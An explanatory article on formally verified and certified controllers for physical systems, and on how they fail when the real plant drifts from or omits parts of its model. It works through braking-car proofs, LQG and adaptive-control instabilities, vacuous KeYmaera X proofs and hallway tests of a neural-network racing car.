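# How verified controllers fail when the physical system drifts from its model

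## What does it mean to prove a controller safe?

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system, which engineers call the plant. Examples include a car's cruise control, an aircraft's autopilot and the software that holds a power grid near its nominal frequency. For some controllers, it is possible to prove mathematically that they will never bring the plant into a dangerous state. A controller with such a proof is called a verified controller. The proof applies to a plant model, which is a set of equations and rules that represent the plant. The real plant may differ from the model at the time of the proof or drift from it years later. How much of the guarantee still holds then depends on exactly what was proved and under what assumptions.

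### The feedback loop and its model

Most controllers work in a feedback loop. A sensor measures some quantity of the plant, such as a car's speed. The controller compares the measurement with its target and computes a command from the difference. An actuator (the throttle, the brake hydraulics) turns the command into force, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again. In *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) draw this loop with an extra arrow for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, which act on the plant without passing through the controller.

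In this loop, speed and position vary smoothly and obey differential equations, while a digital controller makes decisions at separate moments. A model that contains both is a hybrid model. Quesel and colleagues build one for a car on a straight lane. In its plant part, position changes at the rate of the velocity (p′ = v) and velocity changes at the rate of the acceleration (v′ = a). The controller part sets a to full acceleration, zero or full braking. The two parts alternate any number of times. The model leaves the choice among the three settings open, so a proof about it covers every controller that picks from them. It also includes the condition v ≥ 0, because without it the equations would have a braking car stop and then drive backward.

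A safety proof depends on what its model includes and what it omits. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank whose level x follows x′ = f, where f is the net inflow chosen by the controller. The controller may choose an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level and ε is the longest time that can pass before it acts again, so the water cannot pass m between two decisions. *ModelPlex* notes that the equation ignores the influence of the water level on the flow and any disturbance of the flow in the pipes. The proof that the tank never overflows is still valid, but it applies only to a tank without those effects.

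### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle on a straight road, and its brakes slow it by a constant 6 m/s². Once it brakes, it stops in 3.3 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it covers 33.3 m. In general, a car with speed v and braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. This suggests a rule that lets the car drive freely while its gap to the obstacle is larger than v²/(2b), but requires it to brake fully before the gap can fall below that distance. The stop-sign controller in the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues uses the same formula.

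A simulation that starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 100 m would test the rule only for that start. A proof has to cover every speed, gap and sequence of accelerations that the model permits, which is infinitely many cases. There are three main ways to construct such a proof.

The first uses an invariant, which is a statement about the state that is true at the start and that no round of the loop can make false. If the invariant also implies safety, the system is safe by induction, however often the loop repeats. For the car, the invariant is that the gap is at least v²/(2b). Before the brakes come on, the rule keeps the gap at least that large. During full braking, the gap and the remaining stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them stays constant. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the gap never is either. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks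 such arguments step by step, in a logic made for hybrid models. It often needs human help to find the proof because, as Quesel and colleagues explain, full automation for all hybrid systems is provably impossible. *KeYmaera X Tutorial* (Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) estimates that the soundness of its proofs depends on about 1,652 lines of code, compared with 65,989 for the earlier KeYmaera, so the user has to trust fairly little code. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* (Mitsch, 2018) mentions its use for collision avoidance in ground robots and for the vertical avoidance manoeuvres of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

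The second method computes the reachable set, which is all the states the model can reach from given starting states, inputs and disturbances, and checks that it contains no unsafe state. Suppose the car starts braking at a gap of 40 m, at any speed up to 20 m/s. At the highest speed, it covers 20t − 3t² metres in t seconds, which peaks at 33.3, so every state in the set has a gap of at least 6.7 m. One can also work backward from the collision to find the states from which safety is no longer assured, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes. For the car, these are the states with a gap smaller than v²/(2b). Realistic models rarely allow exact answers, so the software encloses the true set in a larger one of simpler shape. *Divide and Conquer* (Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám, 2017) notes that the method can therefore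 prove a model safe but cannot prove it unsafe, since the unsafe states may lie only in the added region. The computation also covers only a finite stretch of time. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to unlimited time by again using an invariant, found numerically, which is a set of states in which the controller can always keep the system, with the system also staying safe between decisions.

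The third method proves safety without computing where the system goes. It uses a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions, which Prajna and Jadbabaie give in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. B must be positive at every unsafe state. It must be zero or negative at every starting state. Wherever B equals zero, it must not increase along any motion that the model allows, under any disturbance from a stated set. B would have to rise through zero for the system to become unsafe, and the third condition rules that out. For the car, B = v²/(2b) − gap meets all three conditions. It is positive once the car has passed into the obstacle and negative at any start with more than enough room to stop. When it reaches zero, the car is braking, which keeps B constant. Finding such a function is generally hard, but when polynomials describe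 the whole system, a computer can search for one by optimisation. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* gives a probabilistic version, which yields an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

The methods have different weaknesses. Set computations scale better than interactive proof, but Hellwig and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified any of the tools based on zonotopes (a popular family of symmetric shapes used to enclose sets), and that rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result. They therefore use KeYmaera X to check the numerical tool's results. Barrier certificates have a similar problem when a neural network supplies the function. Manganaris and colleagues explain that training tests the conditions only on a finite sample of trajectories, so someone still has to check them over the whole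 state space.

Better proof tools can remove these weaknesses, but not the dependence on the plant model. In the braking example, all three proofs take the figure of 6 m/s² as a premise without testing it. The premise covers every road and all weather, and a car with weaker brakes would need more room than the rule leaves it. The model also has no reaction delay, so the brakes act at full force the instant the gap reaches the threshold. Quesel and colleagues call such a model event-triggered and say that it is often easier to prove than a time-triggered one, in which the controller checks only periodically, for instance every 50 milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s covers a metre in that time, and the threshold would have to grow accordingly. The model also assumes perfect sensing, but if the sensor overstates the gap by two metres, the car brakes two metres late.

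### From the model to the machine

Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, writes the typical safety theorem as A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S. This means that if the starting conditions A hold, then S holds after any number of rounds of the controller (ctrl) and the modeled physics (plant). Any of these four parts can make a correct theorem inadequate in practice. S may leave out something that matters; for example, a car that never hits the obstacle ahead may still block a junction. A may be so strict that nobody could ever switch the system on. The program that runs in the car may differ from ctrl, and the real physics may differ from plant. Software engineers can address the mismatch in the program with more proof, since a program is itself a formal object, but they can't do the same for the physics.

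What connects the theorem to the machine is a set of assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the connection a logical form:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

In this formula, m is the model, x is the material used in design, such as training data or calibration logs, w is the real system, and e is the environment in which it runs. The letter u stands for all four together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that if the model satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumptions A hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee G. This A is broader than Platzer's, which covers only the starting conditions. For the car, Ĝ is the theorem about the gap, and A includes the 6 m/s² figure, the instant reaction and the exact sensor.

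A system can stay safe even when an assumption fails. A car with a poor sensor may still stop in time because the driver happened to start braking early. But the proof no longer gives a reason to believe that the car will always stop, or as Mitsch and Platzer put it, "all bets are off". Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but the guarantee follows only if the assumptions are jointly sufficient, which is harder to achieve. If a needed assumption is left out, the system may be unsafe even when every listed assumption is true.

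Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time protection of such systems, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by what it was about, sometimes with several labels, which gave 637 labels in total. The most common label, with 35.5% of the total, was for the mathematical form of the model, for instance that its equations have a certain structure. Model validity, meaning how faithfully the model matches the plant over the stated range of operation, came second with 14.3%, or about 91 labels. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5% of the labels, and the two labels for neural networks about 4%.

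The low figures for sensing are the most telling, since nearly every guarantee about a physical system depends on what the controller can measure. Perception assumptions appeared less often behind safety guarantees than behind claims about performance or feasibility, the reverse of what one would hope. The survey attributes this to many analyses leaving the assumption of accurate sensing unstated, as the braking example did before its simplifications were spelled out. One paper in the collection proves safety only on the condition that no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length, which an engineer can check against a real sensor. Neural networks are often modeled as just another smooth function, and then nobody can tell whether a guarantee depended on the properties of the particular network.

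These percentages deserve some caution because people assigned the labels by hand, and a second coder labelled only 10 to 20 percent of the sample. Li and colleagues concede that the broad label for mathematical form may have included assumptions about sensing or neural networks. Their search also favoured papers with explicit guarantees, so it probably over-represents modelling and verification. Above all, the survey covers only what researchers publish. An assumption missing from a conference paper may have been cut for length, and the engineers who deploy the system may have recorded it elsewhere. The percentages are therefore decent evidence that published guarantees are vague about the link to the physical world, but weak evidence about how often that link fails in practice.

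### Verified and certified, drift and omission

A certified controller is one that an authority or a review has approved on the strength of tests, simulations and safety margins. A controller can be certified without a formal proof, or verified without being approved. Fulton and colleagues list "evidence for certification" among the by-products of a proof, which seems right, since a proof is one piece of evidence among several. Certification and verification also fail differently. To certify the braking car, a test team might measure its stopping distance on dry and wet asphalt and then ask for an added margin. The tests would use the actual brakes but cover only a limited number of runs, whereas the proof covers infinitely many runs of a mathematical model of the car.

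A plant and its model can also disagree in two ways. Mitsch and Platzer list faults, uncertain sensor values, disturbed actuators, dynamics idealised to make the proof tractable, and over-strong assumptions about how other agents in the environment will behave. Some of these can arise after the proof, as when a part wears out or an operator installs new equipment. Drift is a change in the plant after its model was fixed. Other disagreements exist from the start, as when the modeller of the water tank wrote x′ = f and deliberately left out the outflow's dependence on the water level. Unmodelled behaviour is anything the plant does that the model omits, whether or not the plant has changed.

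Omissions from the model and later drift require different checks. A thorough comparison of model and plant before the system enters service can in principle uncover an omission, provided the tests happen to provoke the behaviour. To catch drift that occurs later, engineers need checks that continue while the system runs. In practice the two can be hard to separate. A valve that sticks a little more each year has drifted, but if the model never included friction, the sticking was also an omission from the beginning, at first too small to notice.

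## How can a proof be correct and the machine still crash?

If a real car with weak brakes hits the obstacle, the theorem about the braking car is still true, because it covers only a model whose brakes always deliver 6 m/s². An engineer cares about how the car differed from the model. Some differences reduce the safety margin by an amount engineers can calculate in advance. Others reverse the controller's effect, so its corrections increase the error.

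*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled physical systems, classifies each fault by its origin (natural, hostile, or a mismatch between control software and physics), the layer where it first appears, such as a sensor or the network, and its effect on values, timing or the fit of the model. That grouping suits the design of defences, but asking which part of the plant model is wrong is more useful for finding the step at which a proof stops applying. A parameter may have changed. The model may leave out fast dynamics and delays, the limits of the actuators, or a whole mode of operation. Sensor readings may differ from the true state, or another controller may be acting on the same plant.

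### Changed parameters

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the proved rule lets it drive on until the gap is 33.3 m. If it starts braking there, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 33.3) = 11.5 m/s, or about 42 km/h. Whatever its speed, a car that brakes as late as the rule allows hits the obstacle at √(1 − 4/6), or 58%, of the speed at which it began to brake, so driving slowly makes the collision milder but doesn't prevent it.

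In the proof, the barrier certificate B = v²/(2 × 6) − gap stays constant during braking. With v′ = −4, that step fails because B rises at the rate v/3. B therefore passes through zero as the brakes come on, which a barrier certificate must never do.

An engineer who foresees wet roads can prove the rule for 4 m/s² instead. That proof also covers every stronger brake, because a car that slows faster stops earlier. But the car then starts braking at 50 m even on a dry road. For many parameters, no single worst-case value covers all the others. In Bulusu's example, a drone's payload changes its inertia. The drone then needs new controller gains (the factors by which the controller multiplies the measured error), and it becomes unstable if the firmware keeps the old ones.

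Tolerances written into software can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a power converter steps 24 V down to 12 V by switching 100,000 times a second, with an inductor of 50 µH and a capacitor of 20 µF. For ideal components, the output voltage ripples by V(1 − D)/(8LCf²), where V is the output voltage, D the fraction of time the switch is on, L the inductance, C the capacitance and f the switching frequency. Here that is 0.075 V, and the control software shuts the converter down if the ripple exceeds 0.1 V. If a later production run uses a 10 µF capacitor, the ripple doubles to 0.15 V and the software shuts down a healthy converter. The average output is still 12 V, so a proof about the average would not reveal the problem. The software and the new capacitor may each meet their own specification, because nobody wrote down the assumption about C behind the 0.1 V limit.

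### Fast dynamics and delays

A wrong braking figure changes a parameter in the equations but not their form. But if the model omits part of the dynamics, even a very simple controller can behave in ways that the model can't reproduce with any parameter values.

A simple example is a plant whose state x changes at exactly the rate the controller commands, dx/dt = u, with a controller that pushes x back toward zero using u = −Kx. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−Kt), which decays toward zero for every positive K. In this model, a larger K is always better because the error shrinks faster.

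Real actuators and sensors take time to respond. Suppose each of them adds a first-order lag with time constant τ, which means that after a sudden change it completes about 63% of its response in τ seconds. The motions of such a linear system are combinations of exponentials e^(st), where the possible values of s are the roots of the system's characteristic polynomial. The system is stable if every root has a negative real part. Without the lags the polynomial is s + K. With them it becomes

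s(τs + 1)² + K = τ²s³ + 2τs² + s + K.

The Routh criterion settles whether all the roots have negative real parts without finding them. It arranges the coefficients in two rows and computes further rows from them:

| Row | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | τ² | 1 |
| s² | 2τ | K |
| s¹ | (2τ × 1 − τ² × K)/(2τ) = 1 − Kτ/2 | 0 |
| s⁰ | K | |

The system is stable exactly when every entry in the first column is positive. For positive K, only the third entry can become negative, and it does when K exceeds 2/τ. With τ = 0.1 s, the limit is K = 20. At K = 25, the error in the model vanishes within a fraction of a second, but the real loop oscillates with swings that double in size about every 1.5 seconds.

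At the limit, x oscillates at 1/τ radians per second. At that frequency the plant delays a sine wave by a quarter of a cycle, and each lag delays it by another eighth. The total is half a cycle, so a correction meant to push x down arrives when x is already falling and pushes it further. With only one lag, the loop is stable for every positive K, so an engineer who added the actuator's lag to the model but forgot the sensor's would still find no upper limit. A pure delay, such as the time a message spends in a network, lowers the limit more than lags of the same total length. For a delay of 0.2 s the limit is K = π/(2 × 0.2), or about 7.9. Bulusu describes how such a delay can arise after the proof, when an operating system task overruns and pushes the latency beyond the value for which the controller was proved stable.

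Tests at low gain would hardly reveal the lags. With K = 0.5, the error in the real loop eventually decays at a rate of 0.56 per second, against 0.5 in the model, and a test engineer could easily attribute the difference to noise. The same model of the same plant is therefore good enough for K = 0.5 but useless for K = 25. According to Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, one of the main lessons of the field is that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, and a new controller can fall outside that range.

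### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

Control engineers have long known that models omit fast dynamics, and they use two margins to describe how much of this error a loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, the loop can take before the same happens. With τ = 0.1 s and K = 10, the loop above has a gain margin of 2.

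The linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator picks the feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. Theorists in the 1970s knew that if it measures every state variable, it has a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees and a guaranteed gain margin of 6 dB, a factor of two. In most applications the controller cannot measure every state, so designers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a copy of the plant model and correcting it with each noisy measurement. The combination is called the LQG regulator (the G stands for Gaussian noise). *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

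Doyle proved this with a plant that has only two state variables. The designer chooses q, the weight on errors, and σ, the assumed intensity of the noise that disturbs the plant. These determine two numbers, f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Let m be the actual strength of the actuator relative to its nominal value, so that m = 1 in the model. For the loop to be stable, both of these expressions must be positive:

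1 + (1 − m)df

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10. The first expression reaches zero at m = 1.01 and the second at m = 0.92, so an actuator that is slightly more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 9,996, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Raising q and σ further can make the tolerance arbitrarily small, while the regulator remains stable and optimal for m = 1. Part of the cause is that the filter's internal copy of the plant uses the nominal actuator strength.

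Many LQG regulators have good margins, but Doyle's result means that optimality does not guarantee them, so designers have to check each case. Engineers often lowered the weight on control effort or raised the assumed noise because they believed this made a design less sensitive to model errors. In Doyle's example, those two adjustments destroy the margins. Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for suitably chosen fictitious noise.

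### Controllers that adapt to the plant

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, according to how the plant responds, which is meant to let it cope with changes such as weak brakes or a heavier payload. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several such algorithms stable for plants with unknown parameters. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all these proofs assume the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which reflects how directly the output responds to the input. The relative degree is one for the plant dx/dt = u and three once the two lags are added. Every physical system has some fast, unmodelled dynamics, so no designer really knows this number.

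The algorithms are vulnerable because they change each parameter at a rate proportional to the product of the tracking error and some measured signal. If the signal contains c sin ωt and the error is a sin(ωt + φ), their product averages ½ac cos φ. The controller integrates this average, so the parameter moves steadily in one direction without limit, even though the error comes from a disturbance and carries no useful information about the plant.

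Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that was nominally first-order, 2/(s + 1), with two additional well-damped poles about fifteen times as fast. The system went unstable within 20 seconds of simulated time when the reference signal (the target the plant had to follow) contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant lags by half a cycle. It did not go unstable with a sine wave at 8 radians per second. Disturbances at the output were worse because they could cause instability at any frequency. With a constant reference and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output appeared to settle while one parameter drifted for several hundred seconds, until the controller became unstable. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability. The time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance's amplitude, so a disturbance one tenth the size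 takes a hundred times as long to cause instability, and an hour-long test could show only good tracking.

Researchers disagreed from the start about how far this condemned adaptive control. In an earlier MIT report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the journal version, they limited that conclusion to the algorithms as presented in the papers they cited. The journal also printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, who attributed the problem to the reference signal. A constant reference contains only enough information to determine one parameter, so a controller that adjusts two can end up anywhere along a curve of equally good pairs. Disturbances push it along that curve until the gains are too large. Åström recommended a reference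 with enough variation at low frequencies or, where the designer cannot choose the reference, a check that switches adaptation off when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such variation helps but warned that it may allow only an extremely small modelling error.

Later work supports both sides in part. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reports a theorem under which all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. For some classes of systems and disturbances, a converse also holds, and a poorly exciting signal sends a parameter to infinity. Other remedies change the learning rule. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. The σ-modification adds a leak that pulls the parameters back toward zero. According to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and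 Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), the leak causes poor transient behaviour and unreliable parameter estimates, and the state settles only within some distance of its target. The designer cannot calculate that distance because it depends on the unknown parameter. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) says such modifications are not always necessary in theory, but recommends them because they let a controller handle more situations.

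Projection, which keeps each parameter inside a fixed interval, gives the most direct answer to Rohrs. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded, whatever the reference input, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. The plant is x′ = ax plus the delayed effect of the controller's command, and the designer must know an upper bound on the size of a. The interval must be wide enough to stabilise the plant for every allowed a, yet narrow enough that the loop remains stable when the parameter sits at its limit. For a = 0 and two equal lags τ, the second requirement allows a feedback gain of at most 2/τ, the same limit the Routh criterion gave above. The theorem replaces the unrealistic assumption that there are no extra dynamics with a milder one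 about how slow they can be, which someone still has to check against the machine. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes usable stability margins for adaptive systems as a problem open since the early 1980s, and offers a solution for linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

### Limits, modes, sensors and other controllers

A controller, adaptive or not, can only use the force its actuators can deliver. For example, the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −3x gives dx/dt = −2x in the model, so the state returns to zero from any starting point. If the actuator cannot deliver more than 1 in either direction, the state still returns to zero from x = 0.9. From x = 1.1, however, even u = −1 leaves dx/dt = 0.1, so x grows at an increasing rate. The proven return to zero therefore holds only when x starts between −1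 and 1, a restriction that does not appear in the model. This actuator limit, called saturation, also disturbs any controller that accumulates past errors, because the controller keeps adding to its command after the actuator has reached its limit. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* analyses how an experimental rocket plane's adaptive controller may have interacted with the aircraft's dynamics in its fatal 1967 crash, and describes an adaptive design that allows for saturation.

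A discrete mode is an operating state of the physical system with its own equations, as when a motor overheats and its electronics cut the torque. An invariant proof covers only the modes in the model. A missing mode often comes from software inside the physical system, such as the protection settings of wind and solar plants, and may appear only after a rare disturbance. Even if the model included every mode, checking each one separately would not be enough, because a system can become unstable by switching repeatedly between modes that are each stable on their own.

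Sensor faults differ from these mismatches because the controller can act on false information even when the physics matches the model perfectly. If the sensor in the loop u = −Kx reads too high by a constant amount δ, the controller steers the true state to −δ, where the reading is exactly zero and every display shows perfect control. The causes in Bulusu's survey range from slow sensor drift to deliberate attack. In one attack, a tone at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope resonate, so the drone corrects for a rotation that isn't happening. Reflected rays can also make a LiDAR, a laser range-finder, misplace an obstacle.

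The last mismatch can occur even when every component works as specified. Suppose two teams each install a controller u = −12x on the plant with two lags of 0.1 s. Each team includes the lags in its model, finds that 12 is safely below the limit of 20, and proves its controller stable. Neither team's model includes the other controller, so once both are running, the plant receives −24x and the oscillations grow. Bulusu mentions a related timing failure, in which computers with inconsistent clocks make incompatible decisions.

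### A bad assumption can prove a faulty controller safe

In all these cases the controller is correct for its model. A proof can also succeed for a controller that is wrong by the designer's standards, if the model's assumptions exclude the situations in which it would fail. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) constructs two such proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

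The model repeats four steps. The environment sets the position of an obstacle, a driving program requests an acceleration, a safety controller either accepts the request or brakes fully, and the car then moves for up to T seconds. The environment must leave a gap of at least the car's braking distance. This rule seems reasonable, since no controller could cope with an obstacle that appeared a metre in front of a fast car. The mistake is in the safety controller, which accepts a request if the car cannot reach the obstacle within the next T seconds, without checking that the car could still stop afterwards.

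Selvaraj and colleagues work through an example whose numbers can be read as metres and seconds. The car is at rest, the obstacle is 1 m ahead and T is 1 s. The maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and the environment's rule calculates braking distance at a deceleration of 3 m/s². The driving program requests 1.8 m/s². The safety controller accepts because even at maximum acceleration the car would cover exactly 1 m in the next second. After that second, the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s, with 0.1 m left. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 m to stop. Stopping within 0.1 m would require about 16 m/s², far beyond what an ordinary car can do.

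The prover still accepts the theorem that the car never passes the obstacle. At the start of the next round, the environment sets the obstacle's position again, and its rule requires a position at least 0.54 m ahead of the car. Leaving the obstacle where it was would break the rule, and in this logic the theorem covers only runs that satisfy the assumptions. The reckless controller's acceleration thus causes the model to move the obstacle out of the car's way, and the proof excludes the one run that would expose the mistake. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that checking the assumption while the car is driving would not help much here, because the check would detect the violation only after the unsafe acceleration.

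Their other example keeps the faulty safety controller and assumes that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance within one period. Since the environment always leaves at least that distance, the car cannot reach the obstacle, whatever the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues confirmed this by deleting the safety controller from the model and proving that the car still stays behind the obstacle. The original theorem was true, but it gave no evidence about the component it was meant to verify. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so the model has no runs and any safety theorem holds. Engineers can rule this out by proving that at least one safe run exists, but the faulty example also passes that check.

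The paper gives a condition for catching each error. To prevent the controller from pushing obstacles away, the invariant must allow only states in which the environment can leave the obstacle where it is. To show that the proof depends on the controller, the engineer must exhibit at least one run in which the invariant would fail without the controller. In the corrected model, the safety controller also requires room to stop after the next period. In the example, this takes 1 m plus 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.67 m, but only 1 m is available, so the controller would brake. KeYmaera X proves this model safe, and the model meets both conditions.

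## Which verified or certified controllers have failed in the physical world?

The best-documented physical failure of formally proved controllers involved a one-tenth-scale racing car that ran into hallway walls. The larger recorded losses involved certified controllers, which engineers had approved based on calculated margins, simulations or earlier flights.

### A racing car with a proof

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small car through a hallway and tried to prove that the car would stay clear of the walls. The car measured distances with a LiDAR, and the network turned the distances into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The team held the throttle constant, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

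One part of their plant model describes the car's motion by its two coordinates, speed and heading, with constants fitted to the real car. The team assumed that the car travels exactly where it points. The real car deviates by a small angle, but most verification tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in the formula for that angle, and the team saw no significant difference in the model's predictions without it. The other part calculates what the LiDAR should read. A ray that leaves at an angle α from the perpendicular to a wall d metres away travels d/cos α before it hits, so at 60° a wall 1 m away should give a reading of 2 m. This formula assumes that walls reflect every ray back to the sensor.

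The team wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway would drive for 7 seconds, long enough to get round a right-angle turn, without coming within 0.3 m of a wall. They used Verisig, a program that converts the neural network into a hybrid model. This works because each artificial neuron applies the function tanh, which solves the differential equation y′ = 1 − y². Verisig joins the result to the model of the car, and a second program, Flow*, computes bounds on the states the combined model can reach. To keep those bounds tight, the team cut the strip into slices and verified each one separately. The slices were 0.5 cm wide, or 0.2 or 0.1 cm where verification failed on wider ones.

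A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays. Verisig completed proofs for seven of the twelve networks that used only 21 rays. With 41 rays, it completed the proof for one network, except for 2 of 100 slices that did not finish within 24 hours, and with 61 rays it completed none. Most of the difficulty came from the plant model, since the networks took only about 10% of the computing time. A ray can hit different walls depending on where the car is, and each possibility needs its own calculation.

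The team then drove all twelve of the 21-ray controllers in a real hallway with the modelled dimensions. Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker demand than the 0.3 m margin in the proof. Adding up the published counts gives these totals of safe runs:

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
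|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

With the surfaces covered, about 90% of the runs were safe, and Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in this setting. The runs do suggest that the LiDAR formula was fairly accurate in the covered hallway, but unverified controllers did about as well as verified ones, so the runs do not suggest that the verified controllers were safer. The verified controllers still crashed six times because the covers did not eliminate every LiDAR fault.

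In the unmodified hallway, the proved controllers crashed in 23 of 70 runs. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor registers open space in that direction, and the network steers as if the space were open. Two of the proved controllers account for 18 of the 23 crashes. One completed none of its ten runs, and the other completed two. Both were trained with DDPG, the older of the study's two training algorithms. The four DDPG controllers without a proof did better than these two, with 20 safe runs out of 40. Each of the six controllers trained with the newer algorithm, TD3, completed nine of its ten runs, including a controller on which the verification software had crashed.

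How hard a controller was to verify predicted these results better than whether verification succeeded. The five controllers that Verisig could verify in 0.5 cm slices each completed nine runs, while the two that needed 0.2 cm slices failed badly. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a controller that needs finer slices may be less robust to small changes in its input. But the first five were also trained with a different algorithm from the other two, so the experiment can't show whether robustness or the training algorithm explains the difference.

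Once the team knew what to look for, they reproduced the failure in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. One of the two bad controllers then stayed safe in only 24% of runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 controllers. The team also tried to train a network that could tolerate the missing rays, but failed.

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) returned to the same fault. From 115 recorded drives, they trained a classifier that predicts which rays will go missing at each position, and added it to the plant model. They also trained a "denoiser", a network that restores the missing readings before they reach the controller. With both in place, they used Verisig to prove that one of the TD3 controllers would take the turn safely from anywhere in the 20 cm strip. The calculation needed 8,236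 slices, which took about three hours each on average.

This proof's premise is more realistic but harder to state. On the same drives used to train it, the classifier got every ray right in 87% of scans. In the remaining scans, the steering command could differ from the one the real data would have produced, sometimes by the full 30-degree range. Waite and colleagues left tests on the physical car to future work, so there is no physical evidence yet that the new proof predicts safe driving better than the old one.

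### Robots with proofs down to machine code

The racing car's proof went only as far as a mathematical description of the network. *Verified Controller Executables from Verified CPS Models* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends proof to machine code with VeriPhy, a chain of tools that starts from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. The resulting code wraps a safety filter around any controller, and proofs cover each step of the translation, including rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Engineers therefore no longer have to trust that the program in the robot matches the controller in the model, but they still have to assume that the model's physics is right.

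In the trial, a small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer drove straight at an obstacle from 75 cm away, at speeds between 10 and 25 cm/s. In the plant model, the distance to the obstacle shrinks at the speed the controller sets, so the robot stops the instant that speed is zero. From top speed, the real robot rolled about 2.5 cm before stopping, so the team built this margin into the measured distance. They also gave the robot a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The filter overrode it at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. When the obstacle moved toward the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

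These successes were on real hardware, but at a modest scale. The distance sensor could be off by up to 3 cm, which is at least as large as the final gap. The team tested hostile obstacles and large sensor disturbances only in simulation, where the filter detected that the physics no longer matched the model. The team gives conflicting accounts of what happened next. According to the text, the emergency stop kept the simulated robot safe, but the caption to the plotted runs describes a collision caused by the environment.

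In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) themselves call the robot in this trial "overly simplistic". They verified a richer model, in which a vehicle accelerates and follows curved paths, and tested the resulting filter in AirSim, a car simulator with more detailed physics. The proof allows the vehicle to deviate from the ideal path up to a set limit, here 1 m. While the car drove, software checked whether its motion stayed within what the model allowed. The motion failed this check 3.95% of the time for a well-tuned controller in tight, slow turns, and 66% of the time in wide curves at 29.5 m/s.

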